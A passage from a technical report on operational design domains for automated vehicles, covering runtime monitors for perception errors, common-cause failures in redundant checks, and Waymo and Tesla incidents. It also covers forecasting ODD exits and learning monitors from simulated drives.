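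Researchers disagree about what "out-of-distribution" covers. Hodge and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include leaving the ODD. Dario and colleagues reserve it for inputs that are inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and they require the detector to use only the input. If it also used the model's internal signals, an alert could mean either that the input was unusual or that the model had processed it incorrectly. Leahy and colleagues note that neither out-of-distribution detection nor runtime verification was designed to show when a system's model of itself or its surroundings has become inaccurate.

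### An experiment with three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues tested their distinction on the aircraft system that finds a runway in camera images. Their written ODD requires a position and attitude within a set approach path, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and clear daylight without fog or rain. They checked a public training set of 12,212 synthetic images against the approach path, found that only 7,868 (64%) were within it, and removed the rest before training a small object detector.

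They then built one monitor of each kind. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four image properties, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the detector's internal features with those from its correct detections in training.

The test set had 2,212 new images of 79 other runways, and the detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all images. The last column, calculated from these, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

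| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

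Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, since together they catch almost as many errors as the sum of their separate results. They also say the monitors raise too many false alarms for use in a safety-critical system. The last column suggests that much of the apparent gain came from using the detector less often. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting the same share at random would have caught 8.2% instead of 9.7%.

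The ODD monitor's result is the most relevant to the gap between the two descriptions. The detector was wrong on about 22% of the images this monitor rejected, hardly more than its overall 20%, so being outside the written ODD was almost no guide to whether this model would fail. An ODD monitor is still useful for enforcing the limits that a vehicle's developers have committed to, but they cannot assume it will also catch their model's errors. The three monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones might separate good results from bad more sharply. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* evaluates its driving monitor with the same three measures of errors caught, errors missed and availability lost, so this kind of check is possible there too.

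In a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the images with fog, blur, brightness or noise but left the position data unchanged. The written ODD excludes fog, but their ODD monitor could not detect fog because it had no weather data. In the heaviest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught nearly all of those errors, but it also needlessly rejected 66.6% of the whole set. In the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images, and the same monitor rejected every image. The out-of-model-scope monitor, which depends on the disturbed model's features, caught errors on only 4.7% of images.

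These results favour combining monitors that respond to different problems, provided developers can reduce the false alarms. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, 2026) proposes such a combination for road vehicles, in which a function monitor and an anomaly monitor can together trigger a change of operating mode.

### Linking operating conditions to perception uncertainty

The three monitors above return only accept or reject, but a developer may want to know how much less reliable perception becomes as conditions worsen. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives this from a hazard analysis, using the example of a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian.

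The analysis starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a person, and works back through the events that could cause it and forward through its consequences. The operating conditions that affect each event become the ODD attributes. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the sun's angle and the car's speed, while braking depends on speed and on whether the road is wet, snowy or sandy. A fault tree then shows which combinations of events lead to the hazard.

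The researchers convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. They add variables for the completeness of the training data and the neural network's uncertainty. To measure that uncertainty, they run the neural network repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random and see how much the answers vary. While the car drives, the software enters the observed conditions and recalculates the probability that perception is working safely.

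A small invented case for the robotaxi shows the effect. Assume that its detector misses an object in 4% of cases in rain alone and in 20% in rain and fog together. It is raining, and the chance of fog is 30%. The expected miss rate is

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8%

If a roadside meter then confirms the fog, the figure rises to 20%, even though the detector's own confidence score may not have changed. The same calculation can also help when two sensors disagree about an object in rain and fog, because it gives the developers a reason, fixed in advance, to trust the camera less.

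Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in a driving simulator with changing weather, but they give no figures for how well its confidence values predicted actual failures. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulations can later refine. The method can also learn new ODD limits from simulated drives, but an engineer should review them. In one branch of the published example, for speeds above 57 km/h and heavier rain, the learned rules place the car inside its ODD when visibility is *below* about 2,600 metres and outside it when visibility is above that. The rules presumably fit the simulated drives, but no engineer would write a limit that rules out driving because visibility is better.

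The probabilities also depend on how the network handles causes that occur together. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which a vehicle detects obstacles and reduces tyre grip. Treating these effects as independent would underestimate the risk, because late detection and long braking distances tend to coincide. When an event needs two causes, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's conversion multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the causes are independent once the network has accounted for the conditions they share.

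### When both estimates fail together

The same multiplication is tempting for a monitor. Suppose the robotaxi's ADS misses 5% of ODD exits and its independent monitor misses 10%. If the failures are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5% of exits.

Now suppose that the two use cameras behind a common lens cover, and that water on it blinds both in 3% of exits. This 3% is part of each side's total. In the other 97% of exits, the remaining failures are independent, so both sides miss

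0.03 + (0.02 × 0.07) / 0.97 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1% of exits.

| | Independent failures | Shared cause in 3% of exits |
|---|---|---|
| ADS misses | 5% | 5% |
| Monitor misses | 10% | 10% |
| Both miss | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Share of the ADS's missed exits that the monitor detects | 90% | 37% |

Six times as many exits now go undetected, although neither side has become less accurate. The last row matters most to a developer because the monitor would detect 90% of exits when tested alone, but it detects only 37% of the exits for which the vehicle needs it.

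Improving the monitor's software would barely help. If its developers removed every failure except the shared one, the rate at which both miss would fall from 3.1% to 3%. A separate lens cover would reduce that rate to 0.5% if it made the failures independent and left the two individual miss rates unchanged.

The shared cause also makes agreement between the ADS and the monitor weaker evidence that the vehicle is inside its ODD. If false exits are ignored, the ADS alone is 20 times as likely to report "inside" when the vehicle is inside its ODD as when it is outside. When the monitor also reports "inside", that ratio rises to 200 if the two are independent, but only to 32 if they share a lens cover.

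Two networks can share weaknesses without sharing any hardware. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and everyday photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail on the same images. With the same training data, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.66, and different architectures made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.57, the robotaxi's ADS and monitor would miss the same exit about 4.2% of the time, so the monitor would detect only 15% of the exits the ADS missed.

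They also tried to make the errors independent. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits helped, but not enough. A special training objective could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. The exact correlations do not apply to a vehicle, because the networks were simple, the images were tiny, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit. Still, the finding that separate training does not guarantee independent errors is a good reason to measure the correlation. However, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough for a very safe system could take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

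Redundancy is attractive partly because it appears to avoid the need for that testing. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a vehicle brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors fail zero, one and two times respectively. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the vehicle fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Without that assumption, it would take around 100,000 successful stops to support this figure. But if a common cause made two sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the true rate would be about ten times higher, and the original 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a failure.

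Developers can look for such causes by listing what the two estimates share, such as the lens cover, power supply, map, training images, ODD file and assumptions about how water looks. Werling and colleagues advise including even a weak influence in the risk model if it affects several redundant channels. For the robotaxi, a thin film of water that slightly degrades both cameras may deserve more attention than a fault that disables only one.

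## What happened in service: flooded roads, closed roads and poor visibility

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and carried on at reduced speed. The flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but there were no injuries.

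Cameras and lidar often miss standing water, but this taxi had detected it. The failure came afterwards, in the decision to continue.

### Floods from San Antonio to San Francisco

Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them and could apply the changes itself. According to Waymo, the defect was that on faster roads, a vehicle might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross.

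The recall report does not state whether standing water was already one of Waymo's ODD limits. Under the invented robotaxi's limit of no standing water across the lane, this was a missed exit, because the conditions were outside the limit and the vehicle kept driving. It is less clear what the ADS estimated. The word "potentially" suggests that it had not determined whether the water was a problem, in which case the cautious rule for unknown values would require it to treat the vehicle as outside its ODD.

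At least three explanations are possible. The ADS may have estimated that the water was shallow enough to cross. Its planner may have had a rule to slow down for water but none to stop. Or the ADS may have weighed the risk of driving through the water against the risk of stopping on a fast road, which would explain why the recall concerns only such roads. Waymo does not specify in its report which explanation is correct. A better water detector would help only if the first one is.

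As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to its vehicles' maps to narrow its "approved scope of operation", excluding more conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The report describes no change in how a vehicle responds once it has detected water. On 11 May, NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked it "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to file an amended report. Waymo was still developing the final remedy at that point.

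The interim limits replaced a condition that is hard to check, water in the lane, with ones that are easy to check, such as the weather and the type of road. But a street can flood even when neither indicates a risk. Later in May a Waymo taxi drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Infobae, an Argentine news site, lists Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio among the other cities where Waymo suspended service that month because its vehicles had difficulty with flooded streets.

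The Atlanta incident appears to be another missed exit from the operational design domain, though these reports do not establish whether the taxi detected the water or whether the new limits applied to that street at that hour. If the limits applied, the vehicle or its operator failed to enforce them. Otherwise, a monitor that checked only the revised limits would have correctly returned "inside" while the taxi drove into the water.

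#### Taxis that stopped

On 18 November, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service shortly after 11 in the morning, after tracking an approaching storm for hours and reducing the number of taxis on the road. Some taxis had already stopped in the water by then. Infobae reports that, according to the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, at least five came to a standstill on flooded streets. Engadget describes one that stopped on a flooded pedestrian crossing, and other cars had to drive around it. A passenger in another taxi said remote operators tried for half an hour before they managed to move it to the right-hand lane.

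These stops are hard to place in the four-way table, and the vehicles may not all belong in the same row.

- If water too deep to cross lay ahead and the taxi stopped because of it, the taxi judged correctly that it was outside its ODD. The stop still blocked the street.
- If the taxi could have crossed safely, the stop was a false exit. Other cars did get past at least one of the taxis, but that shows only that those cars could pass, perhaps through shallower water.
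- If the taxi drove in and the water then disabled it, the stop was the result of a missed exit. Infobae describes one vehicle, on Bayshore Boulevard, as disabled on a flooded stretch, without giving the cause.

Bystander video shows only a stationary car, but an engineer could tell these cases apart by checking the vehicles' logs to see whether the decision to stop came before or after the wheels entered the water.

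The rainfall figures for that day also show why a rain limit cannot stand in for a water limit. Central San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres, the most for that date since 1918. Spread over 24 hours, this is an average of

58.7 / 24 ≈ 2.4 mm/h

which would count as light rain. Most of it fell in heavier bursts during the morning, so a shorter averaging period would have given much higher values. But even a perfect measurement of the current rate would not show how much water had already collected or whether the drains were coping.

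#### A pause before the storm

Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the bad weather arrived, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company cited forecasts of severe atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain), unusually high "king tides" and official safety advisories. It also said it wanted to keep routes clear for emergency crews, according to L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. That concern was reasonable after the previous week, because a taxi that stops correctly can still be in an ambulance's way.

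The four-way table has no row for this decision because it classifies a vehicle's assessments while it is driving, and these taxis were not carrying passengers. People at Waymo made the judgement for the whole region, so individual taxis did not have to recognise deep water. The decision also covered tidal flooding, which can reach a street on a dry day. However, it also ruled out every trip on streets that stayed dry.

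### Closed motorway lanes

Over the same months, Waymo's taxis repeatedly entered roadworks on motorways. Waymo gives a chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a slip road and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its vehicles learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

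In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride in May when he saw construction signs, lights and police at a closure in the distance while the taxi sped up. Police chased the taxi, and it eventually left the motorway for a residential area.

Waymo attributes the May events to vehicles "failing to recognize the construction zone", to their giving too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, or to both. These causes look the same from the roadside, since either way the taxi drives into a closed lane, but they need different repairs. A vehicle that fails to recognise the closure has a wrong estimate of the road's status, whereas one with the wrong priorities may estimate the status correctly and enter anyway, perhaps to avoid something in the open lane. To detect the second problem, a monitor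 would need to read the planned path as well as the perception output.

The Phoenix closures were planned, so a notice from the road operator or its contractor could have served as an independent estimate of whether the road was open, provided that it was accurate and on time. The Bay Area events show that taxis running the same software are not independent checks on one another. All seven could make the same error about whether a lane was open, so a second taxi following the first through the cones added almost no evidence that the lane was safe.

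Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed motorway driving on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, changed how vehicles rank them against other hazards, and made a vehicle slow down when it detects that it may already be inside one. The last change is useful because vehicles will sometimes fail to recognise a zone at its entrance. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned works better and allowed remote staff to give more help.

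#### The California restriction

The update did not end the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) amended Waymo's deployment permit to bar its driverless vehicles from motorways. The DMV announced the restriction on 17 November and called the vehicles "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three taxis that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 while they were slowing all the traffic behind them (a "traffic break"). The DMV said the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May.

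| Event | Documented | Inferred diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April (six vehicles) | Did not recognise closure signs; entered planned works | Missed exit, from a wrong estimate of the road's status |
| Bay Area, 18 May (seven vehicles) | Drove between cones; did not recognise the works, had the wrong priorities, or both | Missed exit, in some vehicles perhaps despite a correct estimate |
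| US Route 101, announced in November (three vehicles) | Entered an active closure | Missed exit, cause unknown |
| Interstate 280, November (one vehicle) | Tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic | No ODD exit if the road was open; a poor response to an event |

The diagnoses assume that the ODD requires the road to be open, as it does for the invented robotaxi. The table gives no failure rate because it doesn't include the times Waymo's taxis handled roadworks correctly. It does show that the June remedy was not sufficient, although the cause in November may have been different from the one in May.

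Waymo responded by stopping motorway driving in all five areas where it was offered, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes, and a day later it was still working on the remedy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet.

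Software can easily check the DMV's restriction because a map shows which roads are motorways. A construction zone is harder to identify, since it may be only a few cones that workers put out an hour ago. Like Waymo's flood limits in April, the simple condition excludes many trips that would have gone well. The order also shows that an outside body can make the permitted domain smaller than the developers intended at short notice, and the monitor then has to load the new limits at once. The same order would leave the invented robotaxi, which drives only on motorways, with no permitted roads in California.

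To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

### Tesla and degraded camera vision

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system rather than an ADS, because a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. When visibility is too poor for FSD's cameras, the driver has to take over and may need a warning to realise this. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether FSD detects that poor visibility has degraded its camera vision and whether it warns the driver in time.

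NHTSA reported its first findings on 18 March 2026 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

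A crash without a warning resembles a missed exit in the four-way table, because visibility was poor and the system continued as if it were adequate. The match is not exact, because NHTSA is examining a check on the system's own abilities, and a camera can have a poor view in clear air if the sun shines into the lens. A late alert is different because the system detects the problem, but the driver has no time to respond.

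A shared cause is plausible. NHTSA notes that FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. If the detection system also depends on the cameras, glare could prevent FSD from detecting either the car ahead or the loss of visibility. This is an inference from the design, and NHTSA has not named it as the cause.

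Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that such crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently. Crash reports also do not show how often the system detected poor visibility in time, so they cannot be used to calculate its miss rate.

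#### Where the case stands

On the day it published these findings, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The opening summary, which NHTSA issued under the same title, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and adds six more incidents. NHTSA has raised concerns about both the original detection system and the updated one, but it has not concluded that the alleged defect exists.

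On 2 July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The article also describes a 13 October crash in which a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a police car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. The investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody had established that poor visibility played a part, so the crash is not evidence about degradation detection.

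NHTSA's questions would be useful to anyone who has to judge a monitor. The agency asks Tesla to break the total delay into parts:

1. from the moment an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it;
2. from recognition to the decision to continue or disengage;
3. from first detection to the alert;
4. from the alert to disengagement.

A single figure for "detection time" would leave out most of the delay before the driver brakes. If a car travelling at 100 km/h takes one second to recognise fog and another to alert the driver, who needs two seconds to react, it covers 111 metres before the driver begins to brake.

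NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Developers would need the same distances to set a visibility limit. For each version of the detection system, the agency wants to know how many detections were correct, how many were missed and how many were false alarms. It also asks about updates meant to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and whether they increased missed detections. Even a system that detects poor visibility correctly can fail if the driver does not notice its alert, and NHTSA asks about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

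The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as airborne dust or a light source, that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain that the wipers can remove does not necessarily count. A definition based on this effect captures what matters for safety better than a distance in metres does, but a monitor cannot apply it directly, because it would first have to detect that the system was misclassifying what lay ahead.

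NHTSA also quotes a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is accurate. J3016 gives whiteouts as an example of conditions that might stop even a Level 5 vehicle. If a manufacturer states no visibility limit, a driver has no written condition to check and depends more on the warning.

### Is a flooded or closed road outside the ODD?

The San Antonio incident counts as a missed ODD exit only if standing water is an ODD limit. A developer could instead treat water as an event the vehicle must handle inside its ODD, like a fallen tree. The taxi should have stopped either way, but the choice changes what the monitor has to do.

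| | Water as an ODD limit | Water as an event inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ODD verdict in San Antonio | Outside | Inside |
| What the ODD monitor must measure | Whether water lies across the lane, and perhaps its depth | Nothing about water |
| What the vehicle should do | Start its fallback | Stop, go round or choose another route, then continue |
| How engineers classify the failure | Missed exit | Error in perception or planning |

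There is a good case for the second column, because flooded dips are local and sudden, and a vehicle designed for rainy cities will meet them in ordinary service. DGITM's argument for keeping hazards out of the ODD also applies here. The case against it is that deep water affects the whole driving task. It can cause a loss of control, as ice can, and a storm may flood every route at once, leaving the planner no alternative route.

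The event approach has a serious weakness because the ODD monitor can correctly report that the taxi is within its ODD even as floodwater carries it away. A developer who chooses this approach needs another check on whether the planner responds properly to what the perception system detects. Treating water as an ODD limit provides that check, but a limit as strict as the robotaxi's would put the vehicle outside its ODD at every shallow puddle that spans the lane. A depth limit would be more sensible if the vehicle could measure depth reliably.

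Waymo's remedies use both approaches. The interim flood limits keep vehicles off certain roads when the risk of flooding is raised, while the defect it reported is a wrong response to water the vehicle has already detected. Its June remedy for roadworks likewise combined advance information about planned closures with better recognition on the spot. This suggests putting conditions that cover a wide area or can be known beforehand, such as a storm warning, a high tide or a scheduled closure, in the ODD. Water or cones that appear without notice would be treated as events at first, and as an ODD exit if the vehicle cannot get past them within a set time. By that rule, the San Francisco taxi that stood for half an hour would have left its ODD long before anyone moved it.

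Closures differ from floods because an authority can declare them. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone during an incident. A monitor can then register the closure without recognising cones, although these zones cover public safety incidents and not all roadworks. Vehicles outside the zone must stay out, and those already inside must leave. A vehicle that stopped inside the zone would break the rule, so the monitor has to report whether the vehicle is inside or outside as well as that the road is closed.

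In San Antonio, the hypothetical robotaxi's monitor could justifiably have withheld the verdict "inside" as soon as the perception system reported possible flood water, whatever the planner decided. The monitor would not have raised an alert at the traffic break on Interstate 280, because all six conditions can hold while police cars slow traffic on an open road.

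## Predicting an exit before it happens

Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 23 November because forecasts gave it hours of warning. A vehicle that is already driving also needs warning, even if only seconds, because a monitor that checks only present conditions will report that the vehicle is inside its operational design domain until one of those conditions fails.

Suppose the motorway robotaxi is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, towards a fog bank that begins 400 metres ahead and cuts visibility to 80 metres. Braking at 4 m/s², the robotaxi stops in

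27.8² / (2 × 4) ≈ 96 metres

The robotaxi can therefore travel another 304 metres before it has to brake, which leaves about 11 seconds to detect the fog, decide what to do and apply the brakes. A monitor that measured visibility only at the vehicle would not detect the fog in that time. If the robotaxi braked one second after entering the fog, it would stop about 124 metres inside, where drivers behind it would have little chance of seeing it.

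The 11 seconds shrink to 1.9 if the cameras first detect the fog from 150 metres away. Braking at 2 m/s² is gentler on passengers and following traffic, but it takes 193 metres and cuts the original 11 seconds to 7.5. A filter that waited ten seconds before reporting a change, as the developers might choose for disagreements about rain, would use up almost all of the 11 seconds.

The robotaxi can stop short of a fog bank because the fog stays roughly where it is. But a cloudburst can start directly overhead, and a prediction can then at most give the robotaxi time to stop before the rain exceeds 10 mm/h. Stopping takes about eight seconds, including one to react.

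### Forecasting whether the conditions will hold

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) describes a method for turning a series of readings into the probability of an exit. The method divides time into short steps and predicts *k* steps ahead. The paper's example uses ten half-second steps.

The method separates the true value of a condition, *F*, from the measured value, *G*. In the simplest version, the true value drifts at random from one step to the next, and each measurement adds an error:

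*F*ₜ = *F*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ

*G*ₜ = *F*ₜ + *V*ₜ

Here *W* is the drift and *V* is the measurement error. Each new reading updates the probability distribution of the present true value. To look one step further ahead, the software takes every value that *F* might have, works out where it could drift next, and weights the results by probability:

*p*(*F*ₜ₊ᵢ | *D*ₜ) = ∫ *p*(*F*ₜ₊ᵢ | *F*ₜ₊ᵢ₋₁) *p*(*F*ₜ₊ᵢ₋₁ | *D*ₜ) d*F*ₜ₊ᵢ₋₁

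where *D*ₜ stands for all the data up to now. Repeating this *k* times gives the forecast. If the drift and the errors follow normal distributions, the software needs no integration, because the forecast stays centred on the present estimate and its variance grows by the same amount at every step.

Suppose the robotaxi estimates visibility at 200 metres with a standard deviation of 15 metres, and visibility typically drifts by 10 metres per step. After ten steps, the variance is 15² + 10 × 10² = 1,225, so the standard deviation is 35 metres. The chance that visibility will then be below the limit is

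Φ((150 − 200) / 35) ≈ 8%

Ríos Insua and colleagues forecast measured visibility rather than actual visibility. With a measurement error of 20 metres, this raises the figure from 8% to about 11%. The ODD's limit applies to actual visibility, so 8% is the better figure for predicting an exit.

The system issues a standard warning when the forecast probability of being outside the ODD exceeds a lower threshold, and a critical warning when it exceeds a higher one. After a critical warning, the system should leave automated mode. If the robotaxi's developers set the thresholds at 5% and 20%, a forecast of 8% produces a standard warning. Ríos Insua and colleagues take the thresholds as given and leave finding the best values to later research. They also suggest a warning when a new reading was very unlikely under the previous forecast, since conditions may have changed suddenly.

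The simplest model has no trend, so its forecast stays centred on 200 metres even if the fog has been thickening steadily. The general method also allows models with a trend, and one with a fall of 5 metres per step would centre the forecast on 150 metres and put the chance of an exit at about 50%. The calculation also covers only the end of the five seconds. If visibility changes continuously, the chance that it dips below the limit at some point during that time is nearly twice as high, about 15%.

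Neither correction would help the robotaxi predict the fog bank 400 metres ahead. If the air is clear right up to the fog's edge, the readings at the vehicle contain no sign of it. The robotaxi needs a measurement from further along the road, taken by its own long-range sensors or by one of the off-board sources. The five-second horizon is also short. At 100 km/h the robotaxi covers 139 metres in that time, only 15 metres more than it needs to react and stop.

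#### A test with rocks and puddles

Ríos Insua and colleagues tried the method in a simple simulation of a car with a driver on a single-lane road. The road was divided into cells, each of which was clean or contained a rock or a puddle. The car's sensors detected rocks three cells ahead but puddles only one cell ahead, so the software had to forecast puddles beyond that by counting what had followed each kind of cell so far.

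A puddle followed another puddle 40% of the time but followed a clean cell only 5%. The software raised an alarm if the chance of a puddle two or three cells ahead exceeded 25%. Once it had learned these proportions, it raised an alarm about the cell after next whenever the next cell held a puddle. The first puddle in a group came without such a warning. As with the fog bank, the method can predict that a bad patch will continue much better than it can predict where one will start.

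The researchers ran 1,000 trips of 1,000 cells. Most trips included a skid or a crash, and every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. There were fewer crashes and skids when the researchers raised the alarm thresholds and returned control to the car sooner. Warning more readily had made the trips more dangerous because warnings often led to a distracted driver being given control.

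The software's estimates approached the true proportions as the car travelled. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since the simulated road followed the same kind of probability model as the forecast. Real fog may not follow that kind of model.

### Learning a monitor from simulated drives

A forecast of visibility is useful only if developers have chosen the right limit for it. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) assume that developers can state what the system must not do, but do not fully know which conditions would make it do so. Their method learns those conditions from simulated failures.

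One example is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller corrects the steering. A possible safety rule is that the aircraft must not stay more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than ten time steps. Developers build the monitor as follows.

1. They describe the range of situations in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios. The published program varies the time of day from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., includes rain in a third of runs, and starts the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline.
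2. They simulate many runs and check each against the safety rule.
3. They discard everything that the real system could not observe reliably. The simulator has the aircraft's exact position, but the monitor will not.
4. They cut each run into short, overlapping windows, so that the monitor does not depend on how the run began.
5. They label each window according to whether the aircraft breaks the rule within a set time afterwards. This prediction horizon should be long enough for the fallback to work.
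6. They train a classifier to predict the label from the window.

The third step also affects the monitor's independence. Torfah and colleagues suggest that the monitor should use the weather and the time of day, and perhaps avoid the camera images and the network's own output, because these are what it checks. But discarding data can leave two identical windows with different labels, because the aircraft may leave the centreline after one and not the other for reasons missing from the remaining data. Developers then have to choose one label for both windows, and a cautious developer would choose unsafe.

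#### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

The classifier from the sixth step will make mistakes, which its developers can use to improve it. They run new simulations with the monitor switched on and collect the counterexamples, which are windows where it missed a violation or raised a needless alarm. They add these to the training data, train a new monitor, and repeat the process. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, applies this method to a car. The method comes from a framework that the same research group published in 2022.

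In the thesis, a car had to avoid a parked car. The monitor was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that each check one measurement. Its inputs were the distances from the car's two front corners to the parked car, the rates at which these distances were changing, and the steering angle. The monitor had to predict a collision one second ahead from a window of five time steps. The car braked when the monitor raised an alarm. Cluitmans ran 50 cycles with 2,000 new simulations in each.

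| Scenario | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, final monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lane or different lanes, and the monitor receives this fact | 27.4% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Both cars on the road, lanes chosen at random | 38.4% | 2.5% | 40.2% |
| Car pulls out from behind the parked car | 35.5% | 5.4% | 74.1% |

The first scenario was only a check that the method works, since checking the lane alone gives the right answer. The second result is good, because the monitor prevented most collisions and raised alarms in only slightly more runs than would have ended in a collision. In the third, the car would have crashed in about 35% of runs but the monitor raised an alarm in 74%, so at least half of those alarms were probably needless. All these figures come from the scenes used to train the initial monitor, so they may overstate its performance.

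More counterexamples did not always help. In the third scenario, the decision tree grew from 213 nodes to 415, and in some late cycles it raised an alarm in nearly every run. Cluitmans concludes that it had overfitted, learning details of the training runs rather than a general pattern. A tree that tests one measurement at a time also needs many tests to express a relation between two. For example, a gap of 10 metres is dangerous only at a high closing speed, and the tree has to approximate the boundary between safe and dangerous combinations in steps.

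Cluitmans could not count needless alarms directly, because once the car brakes, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had continued. Rerunning the simulation without the monitor did not reproduce the same run. An operator on the road has the same difficulty, because a stop that prevented a crash and an unnecessary stop can leave similar records.

#### Estimating risk where data are scarce

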